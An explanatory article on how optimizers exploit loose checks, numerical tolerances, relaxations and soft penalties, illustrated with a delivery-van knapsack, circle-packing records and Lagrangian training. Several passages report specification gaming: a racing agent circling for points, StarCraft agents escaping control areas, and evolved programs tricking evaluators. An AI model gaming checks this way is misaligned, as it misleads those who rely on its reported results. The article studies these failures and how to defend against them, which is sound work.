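# How Optimizers Exploit Slack, Relaxations and Numerical Tolerance in Constraints

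## What a constraint is and how a computer enforces it

Optimization is the search for the best solution to a problem among those that its rules permit. Airlines use it to assign crews, and AI developers use it to train neural networks. An optimizer, the procedure that does the searching, works from an objective, which is a score for ranking candidate solutions, and from constraints, which are conditions a solution must meet whatever its score. The condition a program applies is seldom exactly the one its author intended. It may allow for rounding error, or only penalize violations that the author wanted to forbid. The difference is usually harmless, but an optimizer goes through many candidates and keeps those that score best, and these often pass the program's check while breaking the author's requirement.

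Take a delivery firm whose van may carry at most 1,000 kg. Three parcels are waiting. Parcel A weighs 600 kg and pays €300, B weighs 400 kg and pays €180, and C weighs 500 kg and pays €240. Any one of them fits alone; the combinations look like this:

| Load | Weight | Payment | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 900 kg | €420 | yes |
| A and B | 1,000 kg | €480 | yes |
| A and C | 1,100 kg | €540 | no |
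| A, B and C | 1,500 kg | €720 | no |

The objective is the payment and the constraint is the weight limit. A load is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints, and the feasible set is the set of all such loads. Here it contains six of the eight possible loads, counting the empty van. The best feasible load is A and B. It uses the whole 1,000 kg, so the weight limit is an active constraint, meaning that the best solution meets it exactly. A looser limit would allow a better score, and the rate of improvement is the constraint's shadow price. If the van also had a volume limit and the parcels filled half of it, that constraint would be inactive, and a small mistake in writing it down would not change the best load.

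The textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* defines the general problem as minimizing a function f(x) subject to conditions of the form cᵢ(x) = 0 or cᵢ(x) ≥ 0. The van example fits this form if f(x) is the negative of the payment and c(x) is 1,000 minus the weight of load x. An inequality is active at x when c(x) equals zero.

### Who or what does the searching

Anyone can check eight loads by hand. Thirty parcels already allow more than a billion, and then a machine has to do it.

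A mathematical solver takes the objective and the constraints as formulas and computes a solution. Solvers for mixed-integer programming handle problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the choice to take a parcel (1) or leave it (0). These solvers are very large programs. Version 9.1 of SCIP, an open-source solver, has 1,017,718 lines of code, according to *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024).

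Evolutionary search needs a way to score candidates but no formulas. The program copies candidates, changes the copies at random and lets the high scorers produce more offspring. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare the scoring rule, called a fitness function, to a horse breeder's choice of which animals to mate. In newer systems the candidates are themselves computer programs and a language model makes the changes. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) counts FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve among these systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs in the current population and "mutates" them. An evaluator, which is a fixed piece of code, then runs each new program and gives it a number. In the system that *AgenticEvolve* introduces, the language model also runs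 its own experiments between the formal evaluations.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it.

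Language models also go through reinforcement learning, after first being trained on huge amounts of text. A program can often check the answer to a sum or a piece of code, but nobody has a formula for a helpful or polite answer. Developers therefore collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to score highly with it. They sometimes add a cost model, which scores answers for harm in the same way. After training, a language model can still encounter constraints in the tasks users set it, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats the exploitation of flawed tasks in deployment separately from the exploitation of flawed rewards in training.

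### The intended constraint and the enforced one

The delivery firm wants a van that never travels with more than 1,000 kg on board. That is the intended constraint, the requirement the designer actually wants met. The planning software adds up the weights that customers typed in and compares the total with 1,000. That comparison is the enforced constraint, the condition that the program, solver, test or training objective actually applies. If customers round down, a load can pass the comparison and still be too heavy. Meeting the enforced constraint while violating the intended one is nominal satisfaction, and the amount by which the enforced constraint is the looser of the two is the slack. (Optimization texts also use "slack" for the room left before a limit is reached, as with the half-empty volume of the van.)

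A human driver who saw the van sag would leave a parcel behind. Dharna and colleagues observe that designers rely on this kind of common sense without noticing, and leave constraints implicit that a person would respect anyway. An AI agent is bound only by the constraints that are implemented. Some of the gap between intended and implemented constraints therefore comes from forgetfulness, but much of it is deliberate. Designers loosen constraints for good practical reasons, in five main ways.

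The first is the soft penalty, a term that the program subtracts from the score when a solution violates the constraint, instead of forbidding the violation. Suppose the planner deducts €0.50 for every kilogram over the limit. A and C together now score 540 − 50 = €490, which beats the €480 of the best legal load, so the planner sends out an overweight van. Penalties are still popular, particularly in deep learning. Training a neural network means nudging millions of numbers in whichever direction improves the score, so the score has to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly enough to have a slope. A penalty on a smooth quantity has a useful slope, unlike a flat yes or no. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add that a fixed penalty leaves a single objective that standard training software can handle directly, with nearly the same computation per step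 as training with no constraint. They also stress that a penalty lets the program trade the requirement off against performance, whereas a true constraint rules out any solution that violates it, however well it scores.

A relaxation replaces the constraint with a looser or smoother one to get an easier problem. Choosing whole parcels is a case of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast on every large instance. If the planner may cut parcels up, the problem is easy to solve by loading whatever earns the most per kilogram until the van is full. The answer is all of A and four-fifths of C, for €492. This proves that no legal load can earn more than €492, so A and B, at €480, must be close to the best. But the planner can't use the relaxed answer itself, because it splits a parcel, and rounding up to all of C gives 1,100 kg, which is over the limit. A relaxation is exact when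 its best solution also satisfies the original constraint, so this one is not exact.

Checks need a numerical tolerance, an amount of error they accept, because of the way computers store numbers. Most computers use floating-point form, binary fractions with a limited number of digits, which cannot represent even 0.1 exactly. *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, part of the tutorial for the Python programming language, explains that the machine stores 3602879701896397 divided by 2⁵⁵ instead, slightly more than a tenth, and that testing whether 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 equals 0.3 returns false. A check that required exact equality would reject correct answers. JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a guide to a package for writing optimization problems, explains that a solver given the constraint 2x = 1 therefore applies |2x − 1| ≤ ε, where ε is typically around 10⁻⁸. The commercial solver Gurobi accepts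 violations of up to 10⁻⁶ by default.

That figure is an absolute tolerance, a fixed amount whose effect depends on the units. It allows an excess of a milligram if the firm states the van's limit in kilograms, but a gram if it states the limit in tonnes. A relative tolerance scales with the quantity checked. SCIP divides the violation by the size of the limit or of the load, whichever is larger, or by 1 if both are smaller than 1. A setting of one millionth then allows the van about a gram of excess in either unit. Designers could shrink the tolerance, but according to JuMP's documentation, solving then takes longer.

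Sampled checks cover only some cases because testing has to end. A simulator computes its state at separate time steps but not between them, and a test suite runs a program on a finite list of inputs. Suppose the firm weighs its van once a day, at the depot gate. If the van leaves with A and B and collects C on the road, the plan passes the weighing, earns €720 and puts 1,500 kg on the axles for most of the route.

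Finally, the program may apply the limit to an average. Suppose the firm only requires that daily loads average 1,000 kg over a five-day week, and the same three parcels come in each morning. Carrying A and B every day, the best plan that keeps each day's load within 1,000 kg, brings in €2,400 over the week. Carrying A and C on four days and A alone on the fifth brings in €2,460. The average is then exactly 1,000 kg, but the van is overweight on four of the five days. Limits on averages fit easily into machine learning, where the training score is itself usually an average over many examples. In one problem that Ramirez and colleagues work through, a classifier's average predicted probability for a certain class must be at least 70%, which leaves the probability for any particular example open. Reinforcement learning usually uses an expected-cost constraint, which limits the average cost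 over many runs.

### Numerical error, bugs and wrong objectives

Nominal satisfaction is easy to confuse with ordinary numerical error, since both can leave a solution slightly over a limit. Rounding errors also occur in calculations that nobody optimizes. On most machines they are at most about one part in 2⁵³ per operation, according to Python's documentation. In a program that only adds up the weights of loads chosen for other reasons, they will wrongly pass a borderline load about as often as they wrongly reject one. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* says that users can typically ignore tolerances if they choose the ranges of their variables and constraints well. But when a search keeps whatever scores best, it keeps errors that help the score and discards errors that hurt it, so the remaining errors are biased toward a better score.

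The line between getting around a constraint and benefiting from noise is not perfectly sharp. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, classes both as meaningless progress. It describes programs that trick the evaluator into a high score by returning an unexpected type of data, and runs whose scores creep upward by random chance. Only the data-type trick gets around a condition that the evaluator was supposed to impose; the chance gains are noise that selection has kept.

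A bug is different because the code fails to do what its specification requires. Hoen and colleagues traced one in SCIP that had been in the backlog for over three years. A routine that simplifies problems before the main search miscalculated the largest value that part of a constraint could reach. In their test case, it produced 153,600 instead of 313,600, which led the solver to an incorrect solution. The cause was wrong arithmetic rather than a search for a higher score, and correcting the routine removes the problem. By contrast, a solver that accepts x = 0 where the model requires x = −10⁻⁸ is working as documented.

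Optimizers also exploit bugs, often enough that Lehman and colleagues give these cases their own category, "unintended debugging", separate from badly chosen fitness functions. Some of the cases in it look less like bugs than like constraints checked only at sampled points. A simulator that misses a collision between two time steps may be running exactly as written, with a step size its programmers chose because smaller steps take longer to run.

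If the objective is wrong, an optimizer may respect every constraint and still produce something nobody wanted. The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues retell. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that they would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. It violated no constraint, because none required it to finish the race.

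How a designer repairs a fault can decide whether it counts as a flaw in the constraint or in the objective. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that learned to run out of the area where they had control, at which point the game's own, fairly competent software took over and won the battles for them. The researchers changed the rule at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that deducting points for crossing it would have treated the same behaviour as a flaw in the reward. Soft penalties also blur the distinction, because once a constraint becomes a term in the score, setting its penalty too low makes the objective wrong.

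A system needs no intention to do any of this. A solver has no notion of what a weight limit is for, and Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality, though writers on the subject freely describe such systems as cheating and outwitting. It is enough that the enforced constraint allows an unintended solution that scores higher and that the search can reach. This is less obvious with language models, because they can process a plain-language description of what the designer wants, which AlphaEvolve's users supply for the prompt. But the evaluator's score determines which programs the next generation descends from, so a program that scores high by returning the wrong type of data is still used to produce new ones.

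## How much an optimizer gains from a small allowance

An optimizer will violate an intended constraint when three conditions for exploitation hold. First, the enforced constraint admits a solution that violates the intended one. Second, this solution scores higher than every solution that respects the intended constraint. Third, the search returns this solution or another that scores at least as well. The returned solution must then violate the intended constraint, because every solution that respects it scores lower. This holds for any size of violation and any kind of optimizer.

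Real searches seldom find the best solution, so an unintended solution only has to score higher than the legitimate ones the search finds. Even then, the loophole is not certain to be exploited, because the search may stop before reaching it.

To block the conclusion, a designer has to make one of the premises false, and each premise calls for a different defence. One defence is to tighten the check until it accepts nothing unintended. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) did this in *ImprovEvolve*, where they evolved programs that pack regular hexagons into a larger hexagon. Their evaluator discarded any arrangement with an overlap. This makes the search harder, because a slight shift or rotation can make a good arrangement invalid.

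Another defence is to leave the check loose but remove the optimizer's gain from exploiting it. The delivery van's volume limit doesn't need strict enforcement while the parcels fill only half the space, because the optimizer gains nothing by exceeding it. If exceeding a limit would improve the result, a large enough penalty can cancel the gain.

A designer can also keep the search away from the loophole. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model evolves programs and can also train on the results. Each evolved program writes its solution to a separate file and cannot change the file that contains the evaluator. Using a weak optimizer also keeps the search away from a loophole, but only until someone runs a stronger one.

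### What a loosened limit is worth

An optimizer may gain almost nothing, or a good deal, from a check that is loose by a millionth. The shadow price gives a first estimate of the gain. The problem is to maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b. In the van example, f is the payment, g is the weight and b is the limit of 1,000 kg. We assume for now that f and g are smooth and that the constraint is active at the best solution x*.

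At the best solution x*, no small step can raise f without also raising g. The direction in which f rises fastest must therefore be the direction in which g rises fastest. This means ∇f = λ∇g, where ∇ stands for the list of slopes in every variable and λ is a nonnegative number. If the limit is loosened from b to b + ε, the best solution moves by a small step d that uses up the allowance, so ∇g·d ≈ ε. The score then rises by ∇f·d = λ∇g·d ≈ λε. So λ is the shadow price, and it is zero for an inactive constraint.

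With many constraints, ∇f is a sum of terms λᵢ∇gᵢ, one for each active constraint, and the gain is the sum of the λᵢεᵢ. Software usually applies one tolerance setting to all constraints of the same kind, so an allowance that is negligible on any single constraint can add up over thousands.

In a convex problem, λε is also an upper bound on the gain. A problem is convex, roughly, if its feasible set has no dents or holes and the score has constant or diminishing returns. In such a problem, if we subtract the shadow price λ from a solution's score for each unit by which it exceeds the old limit, the result is never higher than the old best score. A solution that exceeds the limit by ε can therefore score at most λε more than the old best.

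The van shows this if the firm may split parcels. The best load is then worth €492 and leaves behind 100 kg of C, which would earn €0.48 per kilogram. An allowance of 100 kg adds €48, exactly λε. An allowance of 500 kg lets the van carry everything, for €720. The gain of €228 is slightly less than the €240 given by λε, because the last 400 kg come from parcel B, which earns €0.45 per kilogram.

The estimate fails when parcels must be loaded whole. The best legal load earns €480, and an allowance of 99 kg adds nothing, because no better combination weighs 1,099 kg or less. With an allowance of 100 kg, A and C fit together, and the payment jumps by €60. Non-convex problems can jump in the same way. In the best packings known to Kravatskiy and colleagues, 17 hexagons of side 1 need a container of side 4.6136, while 18 and 19 both need 4.6188. By those figures, a container of side 4.618 holds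 17 hexagons, but a check that accepted an excess of 0.001 would allow 19. Jumps matter most where a tiny tolerance can cause one, as in the solver formulations known as big-M models.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

The case with the most published figures is the geometry problem of packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. The circles may differ in size. Google DeepMind used the problem to show what AlphaEvolve could do, and many other teams have since tried to beat AlphaEvolve's score.

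*CodeEvolve* (2025) states the constraints. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r lies inside the square if both x and y are between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. With 26 circles, there are 104 wall constraints and 325 pair constraints.

In *OpenEvolve*, a set of slides on an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Sharma gives the intended constraint as "No circles may overlap". Wang and colleagues report that OpenEvolve's checker nevertheless accepts an overlap of up to 10⁻⁶ and lets circles extend past the edge of the square by the same amount. AlphaEvolve's checker accepts no overlap.

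With a tolerance of ε, an optimizer can take any valid packing and increase every radius by ε/2. Circles that touched now overlap by ε, and circles that touched a wall stick out by ε/2, so the packing still passes. With 26 circles, the sum of the radii grows by 26 × ε/2 = 13ε.

This is only a lower bound, because the packing uses only half of the allowance at the walls. Subtracting ε/2 from every radius in a packing that passes the loose check removes all overlaps and leaves no circle sticking out by more than ε/2, so the reduced circles form a valid packing of a square of side 1 + ε. The best packing of that square is an enlarged copy of the best packing of the unit square. If S is the largest possible sum of radii for the unit square, the reduced radii sum to at most (1 + ε)S, and adding back ε/2 per circle gives a loose score of at most (1 + ε)S + 13ε. The same steps in reverse show that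 a packing with this score exists, so the largest possible gain is exactly (13 + S)ε.

The exact value of S is unknown. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) note in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* that proofs of optimality exist only for some trivial cases. They also derive an upper bound on S, using the fact that the circles cannot cover more area than the square has. For 26 circles, this bound is √(26/π), or about 2.877. S must also be at least as large as the value of the best valid packing so far, about 2.636. The gain therefore lies between 15.6ε and 15.9ε, which is about 16 millionths at OpenEvolve's tolerance.

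So the shadow prices of all 429 constraints add up to roughly 16. Many of them are zero. For example, two neighbouring circles in the best packing that Wang and colleagues found do not touch, so allowing them to overlap gains nothing. Although the problem is far from convex, the gain has no jumps, because a slightly larger square only enlarges the same arrangement.

The figure also depends on the form of the constraint that the checker uses. Berthold and colleagues compare squared distances in their model, which avoids square roots. The radii average about 0.1, so the centres of touching circles are typically about 0.2 apart. At that distance, a tolerance of ε on the squared distance allows an error of about 2.5ε in the distance itself.

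### Which improvements exceed the tolerance

The best published sum before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.635862756 under its exact check. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reported the next improvement, from a system of the same name that also evolves programs with language models but needs far fewer attempts. The table gives the main scores and each one's lead over AlphaEvolve in millionths.

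| Packing | Tolerance | Sum of radii | Lead (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | none | 2.635862756 | – |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 10⁻⁶ | 2.635983099 | 120.3 |
| The same packing with smaller circles | none | 2.635982839 | 120.1 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run | none | 2.635977709 | 115.0 |
| ThetaEvolve, best loose score | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359857 | 122.9 |
| ThetaEvolve, best strict score | none | 2.63598308 | 120.3 |

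ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is more than seven times what the tolerance could add, so the packing itself must be better. Lange and colleagues confirmed this by reducing every radius by 10⁻⁸, after which the packing passed AlphaEvolve's exact check. The reduction lowered the sum of the radii by 26 × 10⁻⁸, or about a quarter of a millionth. Since the reduced circles no longer overlapped, the original circles had overlapped by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fiftieth of what the checker would have accepted.

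The separate run under exact checking scored 2.635977709, which is 5.4 millionths less than the main run. This difference does not measure the value of the tolerance, because the two runs were different searches and ended in different places. The reduced packing from the main run passes the same exact check with a higher score, so the exact check cannot be what limited the separate run's score. However, Lange and colleagues report that the search needed more samples under exact checking.

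ShinkaEvolve's tolerance was almost certainly 10⁻⁶, although Wang and colleagues give it as 10⁻⁷. Lange and colleagues report 10⁻⁶ for their own run and say they used OpenEvolve's checking script, whose tolerance Wang and colleagues also give as 10⁻⁶. Wang and colleagues also quote two different values for ShinkaEvolve's score. The first, 2.63598283, is the strict score truncated to eight decimals. The second, 2.635983283, matches neither of the scores that Lange and colleagues report for that packing and looks like the first with an extra 3.

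An extra digit matters here because ThetaEvolve leads ShinkaEvolve by only 0.24 millionths under strict checking, about a sixty-fifth of what the tolerance could add. ShinkaEvolve's loose score is higher than ThetaEvolve's strict one. Wang and colleagues observe that the two packings look much alike. They may well be the same arrangement, with scores that differ because the teams shrank the radii by different amounts to pass the strict check.

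ThetaEvolve's best loose score is 2.6 millionths above its best strict one, almost certainly because circles overlap or stick out. This excess is about a sixth of what the checker would have allowed. The loose score came from a run in which the language model, with 8 billion parameters, also trained on its results by reinforcement learning. The best run without training reached 2.6359834, so training improved the best score by 2.3 millionths, well within what the tolerance could explain. The averages over three runs are better evidence. They differ by 30 millionths, about twice what the tolerance could explain, but a single weak run without training accounts for most of that difference.

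Newer systems score about the same. In *EVODUET*, Jeong, Kang and colleagues (2026) let a language model search the web while it evolves solutions, and report a score of 2.635983 for 26 circles. To six decimals, this matches both the previous best program's score and the score OpenEvolve reached in their tests without web search. A better arrangement may exist, but if these systems have found the best one, any further improvement in a loosely checked score must come from the tolerance.

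Weaker searches don't get close enough to the record for an allowance of 16 millionths to matter. According to the blogger alfredclwong (2025), OpenEvolve at first reached only 99.94% of AlphaEvolve's result, about 1,600 millionths short even with the looser check. The smaller of the two models that Wang and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, got no further than 2.5225. With the same checker and tolerance, the larger model came close enough for the allowance to affect the ranking of runs.

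Evolved programs can work at this scale. One program in *Escher-Loop* (2026) refines its packing at scales from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻¹¹ and keeps any gain larger than 10⁻¹⁵. The prompt in *CodeEvolve* gives the score to beat as 2.6358627564136983, so a lead in the last few digits would count as success. The evolved program in ThetaEvolve passes the exact non-overlap condition to a standard solver, so only the solver's own small errors end up in the packing. This seems to have protected the ThetaEvolve results. A program that wrote the checker's 10⁻⁶ tolerance into the non-overlap condition could have obtained the rest of the gain.

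### Shrinking the circles afterwards

The teams involved treat gains this small as trivial, and for this problem they are right. Lange and colleagues call the loss from their correction negligible, and Wang and colleagues write that one can simply shrink the circles. Shrinking a circle cannot break any of the constraints, so reducing every radius by the full tolerance always produces a valid packing. This lowers the score by at most 26 millionths. After that reduction, ThetaEvolve's best score under the loose check still beats AlphaEvolve's by 97 millionths. Lange and colleagues also recommend searching with a loose check and correcting the result at the end.

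The reply fails when the claimed improvement is smaller than the correction. New records often win by such small margins. Cognizant (2026), a company whose AI agent set a record for 27 circles, describes it as a small numerical gain. The website Packomania lists the best known arrangement for each number of circles, and a table of that kind can rank a packing with slight overlaps above a valid one. Berthold and colleagues warn that solvers for nonlinear problems tend to exploit their tolerances to improve the score. Some of the improvements Berthold and colleagues found were about as large as the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so they report only solutions that pass with zero tolerance. Their record for 32 circles beats AlphaEvolve's by much more than tolerance could explain. It raises the score from 2.93794 to 2.93957, or about 1,600 millionths, while a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would add about 19 millionths.

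There may also be no small correction. If a loose check has let the van leave with A and C, the planner can't trim 100 kg off the parcels and has to remove one. That leaves at most €300, whereas the best legal load would have earned €480. The firm would have done better to search under the true limit from the start. The container with 19 hexagons has the same problem. A valid packing of 17 exists, but the packing of 19 can't be made valid by shrinking the hexagons slightly, because their size is fixed.

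Shrinking also doesn't help when the gap in the check isn't a rounding allowance. Wang and colleagues describe such a gap in a checker that AlphaEvolve's developers published. The task was to find a function whose convolution with itself, a way of combining the function with shifted copies of itself, stays small in absolute value compared with the square of the function's integral. The convolution therefore has both an upper and a lower limit. The checker found the largest value and then took its absolute value, so it missed large negative values and didn't enforce the lower limit.

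AlphaEvolve scored 1.4557 on this task, where lower is better. The same function scores substantially worse under the correct formula, and Wang and colleagues' best score with a corrected checker was 1.4930. The earlier human record of 1.4581 does not hold under the correct formula either, so this case does not prove that AlphaEvolve's search in particular steered toward the gap. Scaling the function down does not change the score, because the convolution and the squared integral shrink by the same factor.

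## Soft penalties and the price of breaking a rule

A soft penalty lets an optimizer break a rule but lowers its score for doing so. Carrying C in place of B puts the delivery van 100 kg over its limit and earns €60 more. With the penalty of €0.50 per excess kilogram, overloading therefore raises the score by €10, whereas a penalty of €0.70 would lower it by €10. The limit holds only if the penalty is set high enough, and how high that is depends on the form of the penalty.

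### Squared and absolute-value penalties

A simple example is maximizing x subject to x ≤ 1, which has the solution x = 1. Raising the limit by ε raises the maximum by ε, so the shadow price is 1.

A squared penalty subtracts ρ(x − 1)² from the score when x is above 1, where ρ is a weight that the designer chooses. The score x − ρ(x − 1)² has slope 1 − 2ρ(x − 1), so it peaks at x = 1 + 1/(2ρ). The optimizer returns 1.05 with a weight of 10 and 1.0005 with a weight of 1,000, and no finite weight brings it back to 1. This happens because the penalty curve is flat at the limit, so a small excess adds almost no penalty while x still raises the score at its full rate. In a smooth problem with shadow price λ, the optimizer exceeds the limit by roughly λ/(2ρ). This slack appears nowhere in the code, and it is largest for the constraints that raise the score most when broken.

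Raising the penalty weight makes the problem harder to solve. *A quadratic penalty algorithm for linear programming* (2018) describes the textbook procedure, which solves the problem repeatedly with larger and larger weights. The solutions approach the solution of the constrained problem, but the penalized problems become ill-conditioned. The score drops steeply across the limit and changes gradually along it, so steps short enough for the steep direction make little progress in the other.

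An absolute-value penalty with weight ρ subtracts ρ(x − 1) from the score when x is above 1, so the score's slope there is 1 − ρ. If ρ is greater than 1, exceeding the limit lowers the score and the optimizer stops at exactly 1, but if ρ is less than 1, the score keeps rising and x grows without bound. The threshold value of ρ, here 1, is the limit's shadow price. For many constraints, *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the rule that the weight must exceed the largest of their shadow prices.

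Designers seldom know the shadow prices before solving the problem. *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) notes that this leads designers to use large weights, and warns that its own procedure may still end at a point that violates the constraints. The absolute-value penalty also has a kink at the limit. Its slope jumps there, which causes trouble for methods that follow slopes. One remedy is to round off the kink by making the penalty quadratic for violations up to ε and linear beyond. In the example, this moves the solution from 1 to 1 + ε/ρ, so a small violation returns. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) therefore guarantees only an approximately feasible solution from such a penalty.

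### When no weight gives the right answer

Deep learning developers mostly use a cruder method. They add the constrained quantity itself to the training loss, multiplied by a fixed weight c, whether or not the quantity is over its limit. Ramirez and colleagues criticize this fixed weighted sum but exempt the classical methods, which penalize only violations, and the example shows why. The weighted sum turns the score into x − cx, which no longer includes the limit. The best x is then as large as possible if c is below 1 and as small as possible if c is above 1.

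With a weighted sum, the planner pays a charge for every kilogram the van carries, starting with the first. It then loads any parcel that earns more per kilogram than the charge.

| Charge per kilogram | Best load | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| below €0.45 | A, B and C | 1,500 kg |
| €0.45 to €0.48 | A and C | 1,100 kg |
| €0.48 to €0.50 | A | 600 kg |
| above €0.50 | none | 0 kg |

No charge produces A and B, the best legal load. A charge on excess weight alone does produce it, provided it is above €0.60.

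Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs in a smooth problem. The task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below ½. Cosine falls and sine rises over this range, so the solution is the largest permitted x, π/6. The weighted sum cos x + c sin x bulges upward between the two ends of the range, so its lowest point is always at an end. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. With c below 1, the optimizer goes to π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. With c above 1, it goes to 0, which satisfies the constraint with far more room than necessary and gives the worst possible objective. Setting c to the shadow price, about 0.58, still sends the optimizer to π/2.

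A penalty on violations alone can solve this problem too, but the weight ρ has to be larger than in the convex case. The total is cos(π/6), or 0.866, at π/6, where there is no violation, and ρ/2 at π/2. The right answer, π/6, therefore has the lower total once ρ exceeds 1.73, three times the shadow price. At a weight between 0.58 and 1.73, an optimizer that starts near π/6 may stay there, while one that searches the whole range finds the lower total at π/2, which violates the constraint.

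The weighted sum works better in a convex problem. If the weight equals the shadow price, the constrained solution is one of the weighted sum's optimal solutions, and the only one if the objective is strictly convex. Problems involving neural networks are rarely convex. In nonconvex problems, a fixed weight reaches only the trade-offs on the convex outer edge of the curve relating objective to constraint. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking whether the desired level lies there would require solving the constrained problem first.

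### The cost of tuning and the missing level

Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and required that at most 50% of its connection weights stay active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a penalty weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly halved the interval between these two values on a logarithmic scale and reached a result they accepted after five more runs, seven in all. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method met such a target in one run.

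The accepted network had 50.5% of its connections active, so it satisfied the constraint only because of an allowance of one percentage point. The previous run, at 46.9%, had met the limit without the allowance. The experiment shows that hitting a target is laborious. Ramirez and colleagues also write that overshooting the target hurts performance, but training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so the experiment provides little evidence of this.

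The classification problem with the 70% average probability is better evidence of harm. The paper tested 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. Weights up to 1 left the average probability at 54% or lower, while the next weight, 2.15, raised it to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training settled at 1.83, with an average probability of 70% and an accuracy of 84%. That weight is between 1 and 2.15, and the paper concedes that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works.

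Their third argument is about accountability. Anyone can check whether a finished network meets a limit of "at most 50% active", but a penalty weight of 0.22 doesn't specify a level to check. A team that lowers the weight has relaxed the requirement, yet the change looks like routine tuning. Developers could also write the level down separately and test the finished model against it, however they trained it. That would resolve the accountability concern, although the training would still not aim at the level.

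Ramirez and colleagues limit their position to non-negotiable requirements. If the aim is only to discourage something, a penalty may describe the problem better, and a hard limit would impose a threshold that the problem doesn't have. They grant that fixed penalties often give acceptable results, but argue that an acceptable trade-off is different from meeting a requirement.

Two of the objections they discuss are harder to dismiss. The first is that constrained training can be unstable, especially when the program estimates the constraint from small random batches of data. They answer that the penalized problem is just as noisy and non-convex. This is true, but a fixed penalty weight does not change during training, and they admit that having to tune the remedies for instability discourages people from using constrained methods. The second is that a constraint satisfied on the training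 data may fail on new data. Penalties have the same defect, so neither approach guarantees that the constraint will hold in deployment.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method also charges a price per unit, but it changes the price as training goes on. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, usually starts at zero. The optimizer takes a step to improve the score minus λ times the amount by which the constrained quantity g(x) exceeds its limit b. The program then measures this excess, multiplies it by a step size η and adds the result to λ. So λ rises while the solution violates the constraint and falls while there is room to spare, though never below zero:

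λ ← max(0, λ + η(g(x) − b))

A fixed weighted sum is the special case in which η is zero. If the process settles with an active constraint, the solution meets the limit exactly and λ equals the shadow price, so nobody has to know that price in advance. On the classification problem, Ramirez and colleagues got within one percentage point of the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, and a run took about 5% longer than with a fixed weight. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) reports similarly smooth behaviour in a simulated ride-hailing service, where the multiplier rose while the system broke its limit on poor service, then settled in a narrow band.

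The Lagrangian method often does not settle. When it maximizes x subject to x ≤ 1 with very small steps, x changes at the rate 1 − λ and the multiplier λ changes at the rate x − 1. Starting from x = 1 and λ = 0, this gives x = 1 + sin t and λ = 1 − cos t. So x swings between 0 and 2 forever and is over the limit half the time, although its average is exactly 1.

The swing comes from a delay in the multiplier, which adds up past violations and so keeps growing until x is back at the limit. By then the multiplier is far too high. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier when they trained a simulated robot. Control engineers know the pattern from badly tuned integral controllers, which respond only to accumulated error.

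Stooke and colleagues therefore added two other standard control terms. A proportional term raises the price in proportion to the current violation. This increase shrinks with the violation, so the price starts to fall before the violation ends. A derivative term raises the price while the cost is increasing, even before the cost reaches the limit. In the example, a proportional term of strength K changes the equation for the excess v = x − 1 from v″ = −v to v″ = −v − Kv′. The new equation describes a spring with friction, so the swings die out. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) shows that the strength of the proportional term determines whether the process diverges, oscillates or settles.

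*SPPID* (2026) shows that the proportional term has the effect of adding a further penalty term to the Lagrangian, as in the classical augmented Lagrangian method, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues recover the right answer at every limit they tested, but only with strong damping. Without damping, the method oscillates or gets stuck at an end of the range. So a moving weight alone does not fix the weighted sum, and the method's success is partly due to a classical penalty.

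Damping does not solve the van's problem, because no price makes A and B the best load. If the firm raises its charge each evening by €0.001 for every 100 kg over the limit, and lowers it by €0.001 for every 100 kg under, the charge climbs to about €0.48 and stays near there. Each day with A and C raises it by €0.001 and each day with A alone lowers it by €0.004, so the van carries A and C on four days out of five. This plan was also the best one when the limit applied only to the weekly average.

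### Penalties and multipliers in reinforcement learning

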